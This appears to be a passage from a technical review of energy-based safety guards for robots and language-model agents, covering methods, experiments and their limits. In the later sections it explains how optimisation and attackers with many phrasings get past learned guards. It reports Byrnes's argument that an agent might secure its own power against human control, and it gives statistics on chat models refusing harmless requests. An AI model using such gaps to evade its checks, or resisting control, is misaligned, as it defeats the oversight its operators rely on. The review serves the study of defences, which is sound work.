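Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's proposals is a hazardous action that the model wrongly assigns an energy of 0. The other proposals follow the bell curve around 1.2 m/s.

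| Rule | Chance of executing the hazardous action |
|---|---|
| Veto | 0.1% |
| Resample until one passes | 4.6% |
| Lowest energy of 10 | 1.0% |
| Lowest energy of 100 | 9.5% |
| Lowest energy of 1,000 | 63% |
| Weighting with λ = 1 | 7.2% |
| Weighting with λ = 3 | 45% |

With resampling, a poor policy makes errors in the energy more dangerous. Resampling is risky here because few of the policy's ordinary proposals pass. If the policy proposed speeds like those in the safe data, about 95% of its proposals would pass, and resampling would execute the hazardous action only slightly more than 0.1% of the time.

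Following gradients exposes errors faster than making random changes, because gradients can combine many small errors. Suppose an action consists of 100 numbers, and the energy has a wrong slope of 1 unit per standard deviation in each. Moving every number by a tenth of a standard deviation in a random direction typically changes the energy by about 1 unit. Moving each one the same distance down its wrong slope lowers the energy by 10 units. The action has hardly changed, but a veto at 1.92 could become a pass, and further steps add to the effect.

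None of the five studies directly measured the effect of selecting plans whose risk the network underestimates. There is a slight sign of it in the results of Deng and colleagues. Their risk network recognised 95% of hazardous plans for the jointed arm in a separate test, yet 38% of the guarded runs still broke a limit. The cap on searches and ordinary misses adding up over a run could explain much of that, and this selection effect could explain some of it, but the published results don't separate these causes.

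The simplest defence is to search less. In the toy example, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 reduces the chance of executing the error from 63% to 1%. If none of the 10 is acceptable, stopping is probably better than trying another 990. Gradient steps should likewise end as soon as the action passes.

It also helps to keep the action close to the policy's original proposal by limiting the size of corrections, using a small λ, or giving the original action a bonus, as Wang and colleagues do. If the policy learned from the same kind of data as the energy, its proposals usually lie where the energy is most accurate. This protects the robot much less in situations unfamiliar to the policy.

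Finally, the system should check the chosen action with a separate score. If a second model detects nine in ten such errors, the 9.5% chance with 100 candidates falls to about 1%. The second model should be trained on different data or inputs, because similar networks tend to make the same mistakes. A hand-set limit on speed or distance is even better, where available. Deng and colleagues use the same risk network to trigger the alarm, guide the search and check the result, so an action that the network wrongly rates as safe passes every check.

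The guard should not use the second score in the search. If an action fails the check on that score, the robot should use the fallback, because trying candidates until one passes both checks would make the final check another target for optimisation. An unusually low energy can also be a warning, as in the earlier failed-sensor example. If a search finds an energy far below that of any ordinary record, the cause is more likely to be an error than an exceptionally safe action.

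## Avoiding actions that lead to danger later

A veto or a gradient correction uses only the energy of the next action, so it can allow an action that leaves the robot with no good options afterwards. Suppose the passing robot is approaching a narrow doorway. It can drive at 0.75 m/s (action A) or slow down to 0.34 m/s (action B). Action A has an energy of 0.5, but the robot then reaches the doorway at the same moment as a person coming the other way, and every action there has an energy of at least 9. Action B has an energy of 1.5, but the person has gone through by the time the robot arrives, and the robot's next action has an energy of 1.2.

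A veto at 1.92 allows both actions, and choosing the action with the lowest energy selects A. Minimising the highest energy along the path selects B, whose peak is 1.5 against 9 for A. Minimising the total energy also selects B (2.7 against 9.5), but the total grows with the length of the journey. Twenty ordinary steps with an energy of 0.5 each add up to 10, more than the total for A.

### Lyapunov density models

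Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, turn the worst-energy rule into a function that a network can learn. Their energy E(s, a) is a density score from a normalising flow, which scores the state and the action together. The Lyapunov density model, G, gives the highest energy that the robot will have to accept if it acts as well as possible from then on:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of E(sₜ, aₜ) ]

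Searching every possible future would take far too long. Training instead starts with G = E and repeats an update called a backup:

G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), γ · min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount, set to 1 for now. For action A, the backup gives max(0.5, 9) = 9. For B it gives max(1.5, 1.2) = 1.5, and the value stays there if the robot can keep its later energies at or below 1.5. A threshold of 1.92 on G therefore blocks A and allows B. Each backup carries information back one step, so information about a dead end ten steps ahead takes ten backups to reach the present action.

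The guarantee follows from the definition. If G(s, a) is at most τ, some next action also has a G of at most τ, and the same reasoning applies to that action. The robot can therefore keep G at or below τ indefinitely. Since E is never greater than G, the energy also stays at or below τ.

Planning a fixed number of steps ahead with the ordinary energy gives no such guarantee. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which it fails. For a horizon of ten, the case could be a robot that earns a reward for moving right along a corridor. The data cover ten steps to the right, but every action available after those steps is rare. If the robot went left instead, it could stay in a familiar situation forever. A planner that checks ten steps ahead finds no rare actions and goes right, and from then on the data contain no way back. G, however, is already high for the first step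 to the right.

### Errors in the long-range score

The guarantee weakens when G contains errors. Kang and colleagues derive a bound for a system with a finite number of states and actions. Without a discount, and leaving out a small remainder, it becomes

E(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ τ + R · K · ε · exp(δ + τ) + δ

Here ε is the fitting error of one backup, δ is the largest error in the log density, and K is the number of steps after which the future hardly changes G. R is the largest possible ratio of the later probability to the present one, and measures how far the robot can move from rare situations to common ones.

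Suppose R = 10, K = 20, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1. With a threshold of 1.92, the bound guarantees that the robot can keep its energy below about 3.5. With a threshold of 6, the guaranteed limit rises to about 95, which is useless. The term exp(τ) causes this, because the average fitting error is a poor measure of the error in situations that rarely occur in the data.

A discount below 1 simplifies the analysis but hides distant danger. With γ = 0.9, a dead end with an energy of 9 that lies fifteen steps ahead contributes only 9 × 0.9¹⁵ = 1.85, which falls below the threshold of 1.92. The discount also makes the arbitrary zero point of an energy matter again. If we add 100 to every energy in the doorway example, A scores max(100.5, 0.9 × 109) = 100.5 and B scores 101.5, so the rule selects A. A normalised model fixes the zero point, but changing the units of measurement shifts it. Kang and colleagues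 used no discount in two of their three experiments and 0.9 in the other.

These experiments involved a one-legged hopper (about 8.5 million steps of data), a lunar lander (1.65 million) and a simulated diabetes patient who needed insulin (1 million). At each decision, a planner sampled up to 8,000 random actions and chose the most rewarding one that satisfied the constraint. Without a constraint, it rarely succeeded. In all three tasks, the planner earned higher rewards with G than with the plain density score or the disagreement among five models, each at its best threshold. The results depended heavily on the threshold. The hopper fell over with the loosest one, reached its target with one in the middle and stood still with the strictest.

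Two details limit what these results imply about learning from safe data alone. First, the planner looked only one step ahead in every task, so the experiments compared G with the most short-sighted use of density. Second, for the hopper and the lander, the researchers manually assigned a very low density to the points where runs ended early, for instance because the hopper had fallen. In those two tasks, G therefore learned partly from labelled failures.

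### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions, which did worse than braking in the block-sorting tests, also take the future into account. Such a function, B, is zero or positive in a chosen safe set and negative outside it, so its sign is the reverse of an energy's. In every state, at least one available action must also satisfy

dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B.) B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves it.

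Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person, and its designer wants it to stay at least 0.4 m away. Then B = d − 0.4, where d is the distance in metres, and B falls at the robot's speed, v, in m/s. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.4, so the speed limit is 0.6 m/s at 1 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m, and zero at 0.4 m. A filter based on B executes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. At 1 m, it reduces a proposed 1.2 m/s to 0.6 m/s and leaves a proposed 0.5 m/s unchanged. This B works only if the robot can change speed instantly. For a heavier robot, B must also include the closing speed, as the hand-made energy functions of Zhao and colleagues do.

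Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn B from safe demonstrations, with no recorded hazards. They create negatives in three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the demonstrations, so that it gives a probability density for any action in a recorded state.
2. Try random actions in recorded states and keep those with a low density.
3. Predict where each of these actions would take the robot one time step later, and use the predicted state as a negative.

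Training then pushes B above a small positive margin in recorded states and below a negative margin in the negative examples. It also penalises B wherever a recorded action breaks the barrier condition. Castañeda and colleagues took the idea of negative examples from noise-contrastive training of EBMs. In effect, −B is an unnormalised energy with its threshold fixed at zero.

The filter needs a model of how actions change the state. Castañeda and colleagues assume dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where doubling the command u doubles its contribution to the motion. The barrier condition is then linear in u, so a standard solver can quickly find the smallest correction. They learn f and g together with an encoder that compresses small camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. One decision takes less than 5 milliseconds in total.

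They tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a robot had to avoid a square obstacle in a room. In the other, a car had to follow a corridor with corners, although its policy only drove straight ahead. The table gives the share of time spent in collision. For the room, this also includes time outside its limits.

| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Learned barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |
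| Density of the next action, loosest threshold | 35.6% | 21.9% |
| Density of the next action, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Disagreement between models, best threshold | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The density filter is the most relevant comparison here because it uses a density score to check only the next action. Even at its strictest, it allowed several times as much collision and altered the policy's commands 1.7 times as much in the room and 2.7 times as much in the corridor. However, when none of 200 sampled actions passed, the density and disagreement filters executed the policy's original action. Stopping instead might have prevented some of those collisions.

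The room also suited the method unusually well. The researchers collected 5,000 short runs with random actions and removed every run that hit the obstacle or left the room. The remaining runs covered most of the free space, so unfamiliar states were nearly always dangerous. In a log of household deliveries, by contrast, many unfamiliar states would be harmless.

Unlike a true barrier function, the learned one does not guarantee safety, because training enforces the conditions only at sampled points. The method also assumes that failure is still avoidable from every recorded state. A five-second driving clip could end half a second before the car hits a wall and still count as free of collisions. Castañeda and colleagues drove the car themselves to keep such clips out of the data, but choosing clips only because they show no collision would include them.

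### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

All these methods depend on predictions, and a prediction can make a dangerous action look familiar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a world model, a network that predicts future latent states. In its simulation, a car entered a region that the data didn't cover. The model predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place, so a score based only on the predicted state would not have flagged the danger.

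Their filter, UNISafe, counts a step as a failure if a classifier detects a known failure or if several prediction networks disagree too much. They set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on familiar trajectories. A backup like that of Kang and colleagues, with the signs reversed, then finds states from which the robot can't avoid such a failure. If the policy's next action would lead to one of these states, a learned fallback policy takes over.

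In a test that came close to learning from safe-only data, a simulated car had 1,000 safe trajectories and no examples of the forbidden region. The filter recognised only 56% of unsafe states when it used a density score for the predicted state, 87% when it scored the state and action together, and 95% when it used disagreement between the networks.

In a harder test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each result in the table comes from 1,000 starting positions.

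| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Labelled failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Successful runs only | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Labelled failures and density score | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Labelled failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Labelled failures and total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

Learning only from successful runs reduced failures by about a third, slightly more than using labels did. Combining labels with disagreement halved failures. Using total uncertainty, which includes random variation as well as lack of knowledge, led to the fewest failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

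A filter has to refuse more safe actions when the latent state loses information that distinguishes them from hazardous ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous examples, a filter that makes one decision per cell can't stop the hazardous actions without also refusing the safe ones. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples lie in such mixed cells, the filter must refuse at least 20% of all safe examples to stop every recorded hazard. Of the three designs they compared in a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and hazardous examples, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

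### Whether the policy will take the safe route

G assumes that the robot will choose the best action at every later step, but its policy may not. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, address this for vision-language-action policies, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the simplest version of their ideal rule, the new probability of an action is proportional to

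π(a) · P(this policy finishes the task safely after a)

If the policy chooses action A with probability 70% and action B with probability 30%, and its chances of finishing safely afterward are 10% and 90%, the products are 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B. Normalizing them gives B a probability of 79%. A "safe dead end" is an action that passes a one-step check but leaves this policy no chance of finishing safely, even if another controller could.

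That chance is too slow to calculate during a run, so the practical version, VICS-G, estimates future prospects from recent events. It re-evaluates an action mainly when the policy repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision. Its safety information comes from the simulator, and it uses no energy or density score. In three household tasks with two policies each, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original.

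The largest reduction in safety cost came when a robot searched for an object. The cost fell from 7.97 to 3.39 per run, and the success rate fell from 78% to 75.5%. A competing rule that considered only the next block of movements reduced the cost to 0.93, but its success rate dropped to 67.5%. Its runs were also shorter, so the lower cost may partly reflect the robot abandoning the search.

This reduction probably came from other parts of the method, such as not repeating failed moves, rather than from predicting the future. In a separate comparison, removing the term for future prospects generally made results slightly worse, but in this setting the cost fell and success rose by 3 points. Nguyen and colleagues also tested real look-ahead once per run, simulating four continuations for each of up to three actions. This increased the number of runs completed without any safety cost from 48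 to 52 out of 172, a difference too small to be conclusive.

### When the world changes

Apart from VICS-G, these methods mostly steer the robot towards familiar states and actions, assuming that what is familiar is safe. That assumption fails for common hazards such as the blind corner. It can also fail suddenly when the surroundings change.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car that had been trained on an ordinary floor and then entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The prediction networks had all been trained on data from the ordinary floor, so they made similar wrong predictions of the car's position. Their disagreement stayed low, and UNISafe and two other latent filters failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle.

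Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. It uses the worst safety value among all latent states within a certain radius of the next prediction. The radius grows after large errors, up to a fixed maximum, and shrinks after accurate predictions. In the slippery zone, the errors grew and the filter steered the car away in time. But the filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first slip causes the accident.

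In other cases, no familiar action is safe. If a trolley rolls towards the passing robot in a narrow corridor, the robot may have to reverse at 1.2 m/s, which nobody has recorded it doing. A high G for every available action would at least show that the robot has no familiar action to take. In this situation, Kang and colleagues' planner uses a learned policy to find the action with the lowest G, and so the most familiar one. A robot near people needs a fallback that doesn't depend on familiarity, such as an evasive movement based on measured distances.

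### When nobody has demonstrated a recovery

Careful operators rarely get into dangerous situations, so their logs contain few examples of recovering from one. Suppose someone pushes the passing robot to within 30 cm of a person. Driving on at that distance has an energy of 5 at every step. Backing away has an energy of 12 for one step, because the robot never reversed in the log, and 1 at every step after that. Under the worst-energy rule, the robot drives on because 5 is lower than 12. Over five steps, the energies add up to 16 for backing away and 25 for driving on, so using the sum leads to the better choice in this case.

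Kang and colleagues show how much the data matter with a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller corrects it. When the recorded actions are random and mostly close to zero, the system can stay in the densest part of the data only if it starts within a very small region. When the data come from a controller that keeps returning the system to the centre, the system can start from most of the dense region and stay there.

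The data in the main experiments were favourable in this respect. Kang and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions for the hopper and the lander, so the expert often had to correct its course. Castañeda and colleagues' room data included random movements in all directions near the obstacle. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, the recorded cars took evasive action whenever they came close to danger. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) makes the need for such data explicit. Its filter for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets worked well only with data from both the ordinary policy and the safety policy.

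Developers can record recoveries by starting supervised runs in bad positions, but these recordings add dangerous positions to the training data. As with near-misses, a small share of them could lower the energy enough for the robot to enter such positions without triggering an alarm. It is probably better to use the recordings only to train the dynamics model, the fallback and the conditional energy of actions, and to leave them out of the training data for the separate state score.

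Mootz and colleagues count a state as recoverable only if a fixed backup policy can get from there to a safe resting condition without a failure on the way, regardless of how familiar the state is. To test this, developers have to run the backup policy from many bad positions, and repeat the tests if they change the policy.

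## Energy-based guards for general-purpose AI agents

A software agent can often stop more safely than a robot near people. Withholding an email rarely hurts anyone, although stopping halfway through a database transfer might. But a software agent's actions are harder to score. A general-purpose agent runs on a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agent acts by writing messages, running code and calling tools such as a calendar or a payment system.

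### Scoring text and tool calls

Text is easier to score than movement in one respect, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a message's tokens gives the probability of the whole message, without an unknown partition function. The negative logarithm of that probability is a density score, but it mostly reflects length and wording. If an ordinary token adds 2 units, a polite email of 200 tokens scores 400, while a ten-token command that deletes a folder of client records scores 20. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but hides small changes. If swapping the recipient's address for a stranger's adds 10 units, the email's average rises by only 0.05.

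Text also has no natural measure of distance. A stray space in a delete command can wipe a whole disk instead of one folder, while two emails with no words in common can mean the same thing. Since no action lies halfway between sending a file and deleting it, the guard can't make small adjustments to a tool call to lower its energy. It can still veto the call, ask for another or choose among several.

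Some harm depends on facts outside the text. Resetting a password is routine if the account's owner asks for it and a break-in if someone impersonates the owner, yet the request and the tool call may be identical. Other harm comes from combining ordinary steps. Suppose an office agent opens the client list in 5% of sessions and emails someone outside the company in 20%. Scored separately, these steps have energies of 3.0 and 1.6. If they were independent, both would occur in 1% of sessions, with an energy of 4.6. If they occur together in only 1 of 10,000 logged sessions, the pair has an energy of 9.2. To detect such a rare pair, the model has to score the email given everything the agent did before it. Real sessions can have hundreds of steps and rarely repeat exactly, so the model also has to learn which earlier steps matter.

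Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs to get past the guard. If the guard misses 1% of the ways to phrase a harmful request, an attacker who tries 100 independent phrasings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't bound the miss rate.

Honest users also pose a problem for the guard, because they want a general-purpose agent to handle tasks that nobody has logged. A delivery robot can reasonably refuse most unfamiliar actions, but a general-purpose agent that did so would be of little use.

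### LeCun's agent with fixed guardrails

LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous agents also uses energies, but its safety doesn't come from familiarity. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes an agent that plans by searching for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = C_task(final state) + Σₜ C_guard(sₜ)

A learned world model predicts the states sₜ that the actions would lead to. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and the guardrail costs penalise danger at every step. Designers fix the guardrail costs in advance, and training can't change them. In LeCun's 2022 paper, a fixed "intrinsic cost" measures the agent's present discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort so the agent can account for consequences beyond its planning horizon.

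LeCun also calls the intrinsic cost an energy, so it is easily confused with an energy fitted to safe data. In his slides, he explains energy-based models separately, as a way to learn which futures are compatible with the past. If a robot drives straight at a person, a collision is predictable, so such a model would give it low energy, even though its guardrail cost should be very high. The guardrail is therefore closer to the hand-designed energy functions used in safe control.

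The guardrails are also terms in a sum, so the agent can accept a higher guardrail cost in exchange for a lower task cost. If a shortcut lowers the task cost by 10 and raises the guardrail cost by 8, the agent takes it. A designer would have to make the guardrail costs very large or turn them into hard limits to prevent this.

LeCun offers this architecture as a replacement for language models, which he considers uncontrollable. He argues that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but they aren't permanent if an agent checks and corrects its own work.

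### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Some guardrails are easy to write by hand, such as a limit on force or heat. LeCun (2022) also suggests costs that depend on whether nearby people feel joy or pain, which no simple sensor measures. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, asks how anyone would build these. Since LeCun says little about it, Byrnes suggests having people label video frames for joy, pain and praise, training a network to predict the labels, and then freezing the network.

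Both learned parts must then score inputs unlike their training data: the frozen network scores whatever the agent later perceives, and the critic scores plans that nobody has tried. In Byrnes's example for the network, an agent keeps people strapped to beds on a heroin drip. They are delirious, but they show joy and praise the agent, so the network could give an excellent score. The critic may wrongly give some bizarre plan a high score, and an agent that searches a wide range of plans will tend to find it, just as a search for low-energy actions finds actions whose energy is wrongly low.

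Byrnes adds that other drives in the paper, such as avoiding hunger (a low battery), work against human control. An agent that expects people not to recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's internal variables, not raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might make the network's task easier but saw no reason it would remove the problem. Labelling would become harder, because people would have to interpret those variables, and their meaning would shift as the world model learned while the cost module stayed fixed. Another commenter proposed training more networks to translate the variables into readable text and updating the world model very slowly, perhaps with little change over five years. This might keep the parts consistent, but the agent would learn very little about a changing world.

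A third suggestion was to learn what people feel from large amounts of unlabelled video. Byrnes replied that a network that predicts the next frame provides no way to read out how someone feels, so a labelled step is still necessary. Another commenter suggested predicting the judgment that well-informed people would make of an outcome, but acknowledged that an AI could understand their judgment and still be hard to steer by it. Byrnes agreed that the proposal could be made less bad, but said that nobody has a cost function that gives strong reason to expect a safe result.

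Byrnes also considers penalising the agent for entering unfamiliar situations, which is essentially what an energy function fitted to safe data would do. He sees this as the start of a promising idea, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

His strongest claim is that the proposal as written would almost certainly produce an AI that wants to kill people. This goes further than the evidence allows, because he has to infer the design from a few sentences. The narrower objection seems right to me, since none of the replies removes the need for a learned part to judge unfamiliar situations while a planner optimizes against it.

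### A bound over many plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) deal with unfamiliar situations by keeping many theories of the world and taking the pessimistic ones seriously. Each theory predicts the data and the chance that an action causes harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability, which rises if the theory predicted past data well.

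Take an invented case with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 3.6%, which would be far too low if C or D were true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 0.05, C qualifies because its probability of 8% is more than 0.05 × 98%, but D does not because its probability is below the required 5%. The estimated risk is therefore 20%. With α = 0.01, D also qualifies and the estimate is 90%.

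Their theorem states that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this estimate, at any time and for any action. It doesn't require independent data, so it covers an agent whose own actions change what it observes. But the true theory must be on a countable list and have a non-zero prior probability, and the posterior probabilities must be exact. The theories must also include a notion of harm. An energy fitted to safe data needs none of this, but it measures how rare an action is, whereas the Bayesian estimate measures how dangerous it is. Standing still, for example, would get a low Bayesian estimate unless some plausible theory predicted that it would hurt someone.

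For independent data, a simpler rule is to use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. In the table, that is theory D, whose product is 0.018, compared with 0.016 for C. The guarantee holds only after some number of observations, and the theorem doesn't give that number.

The experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. With 1,024 equally likely theories of how the arms pay, 95% confidence would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. But when α was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action. With intermediate values, the guard did about as well as the plain weighted average, and with values near 1, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. The experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule beats averaging at a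 useful setting.

Even a guard that knew the true theory performed badly if it allowed a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions at that risk, the chance of an explosion is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to compute the posterior for realistic theories, how to limit excessive caution and how to express harm in ordinary language. The sixth is how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator, so replacing an energy with a probability of harm doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the estimator through optimisation.

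### Gatekeepers with a different free energy

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, use another quantity called energy. Their starting point is variational free energy, a measure from statistics and neuroscience of how well a set of beliefs q about hidden facts x explains an observation o:

F(q) = average of −log p(x, o) under q − entropy of q

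This quantity assigns a number to a whole distribution of beliefs, whereas an EBM's energy assigns one to a single input. Walters and colleagues turn the quantity into a risk measure by replacing part of the model with a preference distribution proportional to exp(−βL), where L is a loss that the stakeholders write by hand. No part of this formula comes from safe data, although it looks like the Gibbs distribution.

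The experiment also omits the entropy term, because the gatekeepers can observe everything. The risk is then a car's expected loss over the next ten steps, with later steps counting less. The loss combines collisions, speed, and closeness to other cars.

The simulated motorway had 24 cars, half of them background traffic. The other 12 normally drove aggressively, and gatekeepers controlled either four or all 12 of them. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures and averaged its risk estimate with those of its neighbours. It switched the car to defensive driving when the risk rose above 2.2 and back when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds prevented constant switching. Each setting ran 1,200 times for up to 80 steps.

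With four gatekeepers, crashes were slightly but measurably rarer than when every car drove aggressively. With 12 gatekeepers, crashes stayed close to the level of all-defensive driving for the first half of the run, but then diverged from it. Around step 25, the average loss was clearly lower than with either fixed style. Typically, 10% to 40% of the cars drove defensively. Walters and colleagues plot the crash results as curves without giving percentages, so the size of the benefit is hard to compare with other methods.

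The gatekeepers had an accurate simulator and a loss function that the designers assumed was correct. The results therefore support looking ahead and slowing down, but not free energy in particular. An office agent has no comparable simulator for predicting what a colleague will do with an email.

### Energies on a language model's activations

Text is discrete, but the activations inside a language model are lists of continuous numbers, so gradients work on them. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) trains an EBM on activations collected while a chat model responds to harmless and harmful requests. Activations count as good when the model helpfully answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one, and as bad when it refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. Training lowers the energy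 of good activations relative to bad ones. While the model writes, the method moves the activations in each chosen layer a step down the energy gradient, just as the robot actions were corrected.

This method learns from both good and bad examples, not from safe data alone. With this training loss, the ideal energy is, up to scale and a constant, log p_bad(h) − log p_good(h). The labels supply the hazard term, log p_bad(h), which a plain energy lacks. They are crude, because a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

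| Share of requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that models often refuse | 57.3% | 82.6% | 14.8% | 78.4% |
| Harmful requests | 10.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Steering made both models much more helpful, and scores on general knowledge stayed the same. It barely changed how often they answered harmful requests, though the rate rose slightly for Llama 2. On Llama 3.1, the best competing method came within 1.5 points of steering on harmless requests, but the model answered 13.5% of harmful ones. So the energy is useful for correcting excessive refusals, but these chat tests involve no tools and provide little evidence that it would stop a dangerous action.

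*BarrierSteer* (2026) is closer to the barrier functions from robotics. It learns a safe region of activations and adjusts the model's activations during generation to keep them inside that region, but it again learns the region from safety labels. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a model's internal states to derive a safety score for whole agent runs, and the score covers risks that emerge only over several steps.

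### Detectors trained on harmless data

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest match to safe-only learning, a detector called T3 trained on about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three networks each turn a prompt into a list of numbers. For each network, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt lies among its neighbours, such as whether it falls close to a known safe prompt. T3 then scores the resulting 12 numbers with a density model fitted to safe prompts, or with a similar one-class detector as a substitute.

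When each method was set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in one collection, T3 reportedly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%. On another collection, the figures were 3.5% and 61.7%.

However, in these tests the harmful examples come from the benchmark and the safe ones from the held-out part of T3's own corpus. The two collections just mentioned are tweets, while the safe corpus is mostly instructions to an assistant, so a detector that recognised only tweets, not harm, would do very well. The multilingual test has the same weakness. T3 learned from English, so if the safe examples are English and the harmful ones are not, flagging every foreign language would get a near-perfect score. Ganguly and colleagues provide better evidence on a separate benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, where they report 75% fewer false refusals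 than with traditional methods.

They also argue that attacks must deviate from typical language. That is plausible for strings of odd symbols or elaborate role-play, but an attacker can ask for a colleague's home address in ordinary words. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes a useful separate measure of how often a detector flags harmless text from unfamiliar domains.

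Some detectors for agents learn normal sequences of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of the calls, which an operator can record without access to the model. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), *TraceAegis* reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario.

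*TrajAD* (2026) generates negative examples by altering a step in a correct run and completing the run from there. Its anomalies include endless loops and redundant steps, so an alarm may mean only that the agent is wasting time.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) provides more direct evidence against simple safe-only methods. In its experiments, standard unsupervised detectors ran quickly but missed differences in meaning between agent plans. The paper's network, trained with a combined loss, reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests in 32 milliseconds. Language-model judges reached up to 0.95 but took more than half a second.

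### Guards trained on labelled steps

The main alternative is a supervised guard that uses the context to assess each tool call before the agent executes it. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) receives the user's request, the history, the tool descriptions and the planned call, and returns a safety rating. It can therefore take into account that an email contains a client list from three steps earlier, if it was trained to do so.

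*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) generates pairs of training runs that share the same context and differ only at the risky step, so the guard learns which actions are dangerous in a given context rather than which contexts look suspicious. On two benchmarks of agents under attack, the guard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% relative to no guard, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 points. If 30 of 100 attacks succeeded without the guard, a reduction of this size would leave about seven. The same pairs could supply negative examples for a conditional energy, but the result would no longer be a model of safe data alone.

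Another option is to filter risky tools from the list before the agent chooses, as *SafeMCP* (2026) does. Its look-ahead is meant to keep the agent from gaining more power than the task needs. *SafeMCP* also points out that general language-model guards often overlook tool calls that look harmless but lead to catastrophic failures.

### The proposed Safety Governor

*Implementing HATI-EBM* (2026), a preprint on the open repository Zenodo, proposes placing a small EBM beneath a language model as a "Safety Governor". The EBM would score the system's state and the course of the conversation. The governor would dampen the model's output more strongly as the energy approached a threshold, and could reject the output altogether. The preprint claims 40% to 60% fewer violations than with rule-based filters applied after generation, and 3% to 8% more delay. The results are described as prototype-level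 and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed, so it is best read as a design proposal.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published controlled test of an energy-based guard on an agent that uses tools. Such a test would need to compare the energy-based guard with a supervised one on the same agent, at the same false alarm rate. It should include kinds of harmless tasks that are missing from the training data, and attackers who can adapt to each guard.
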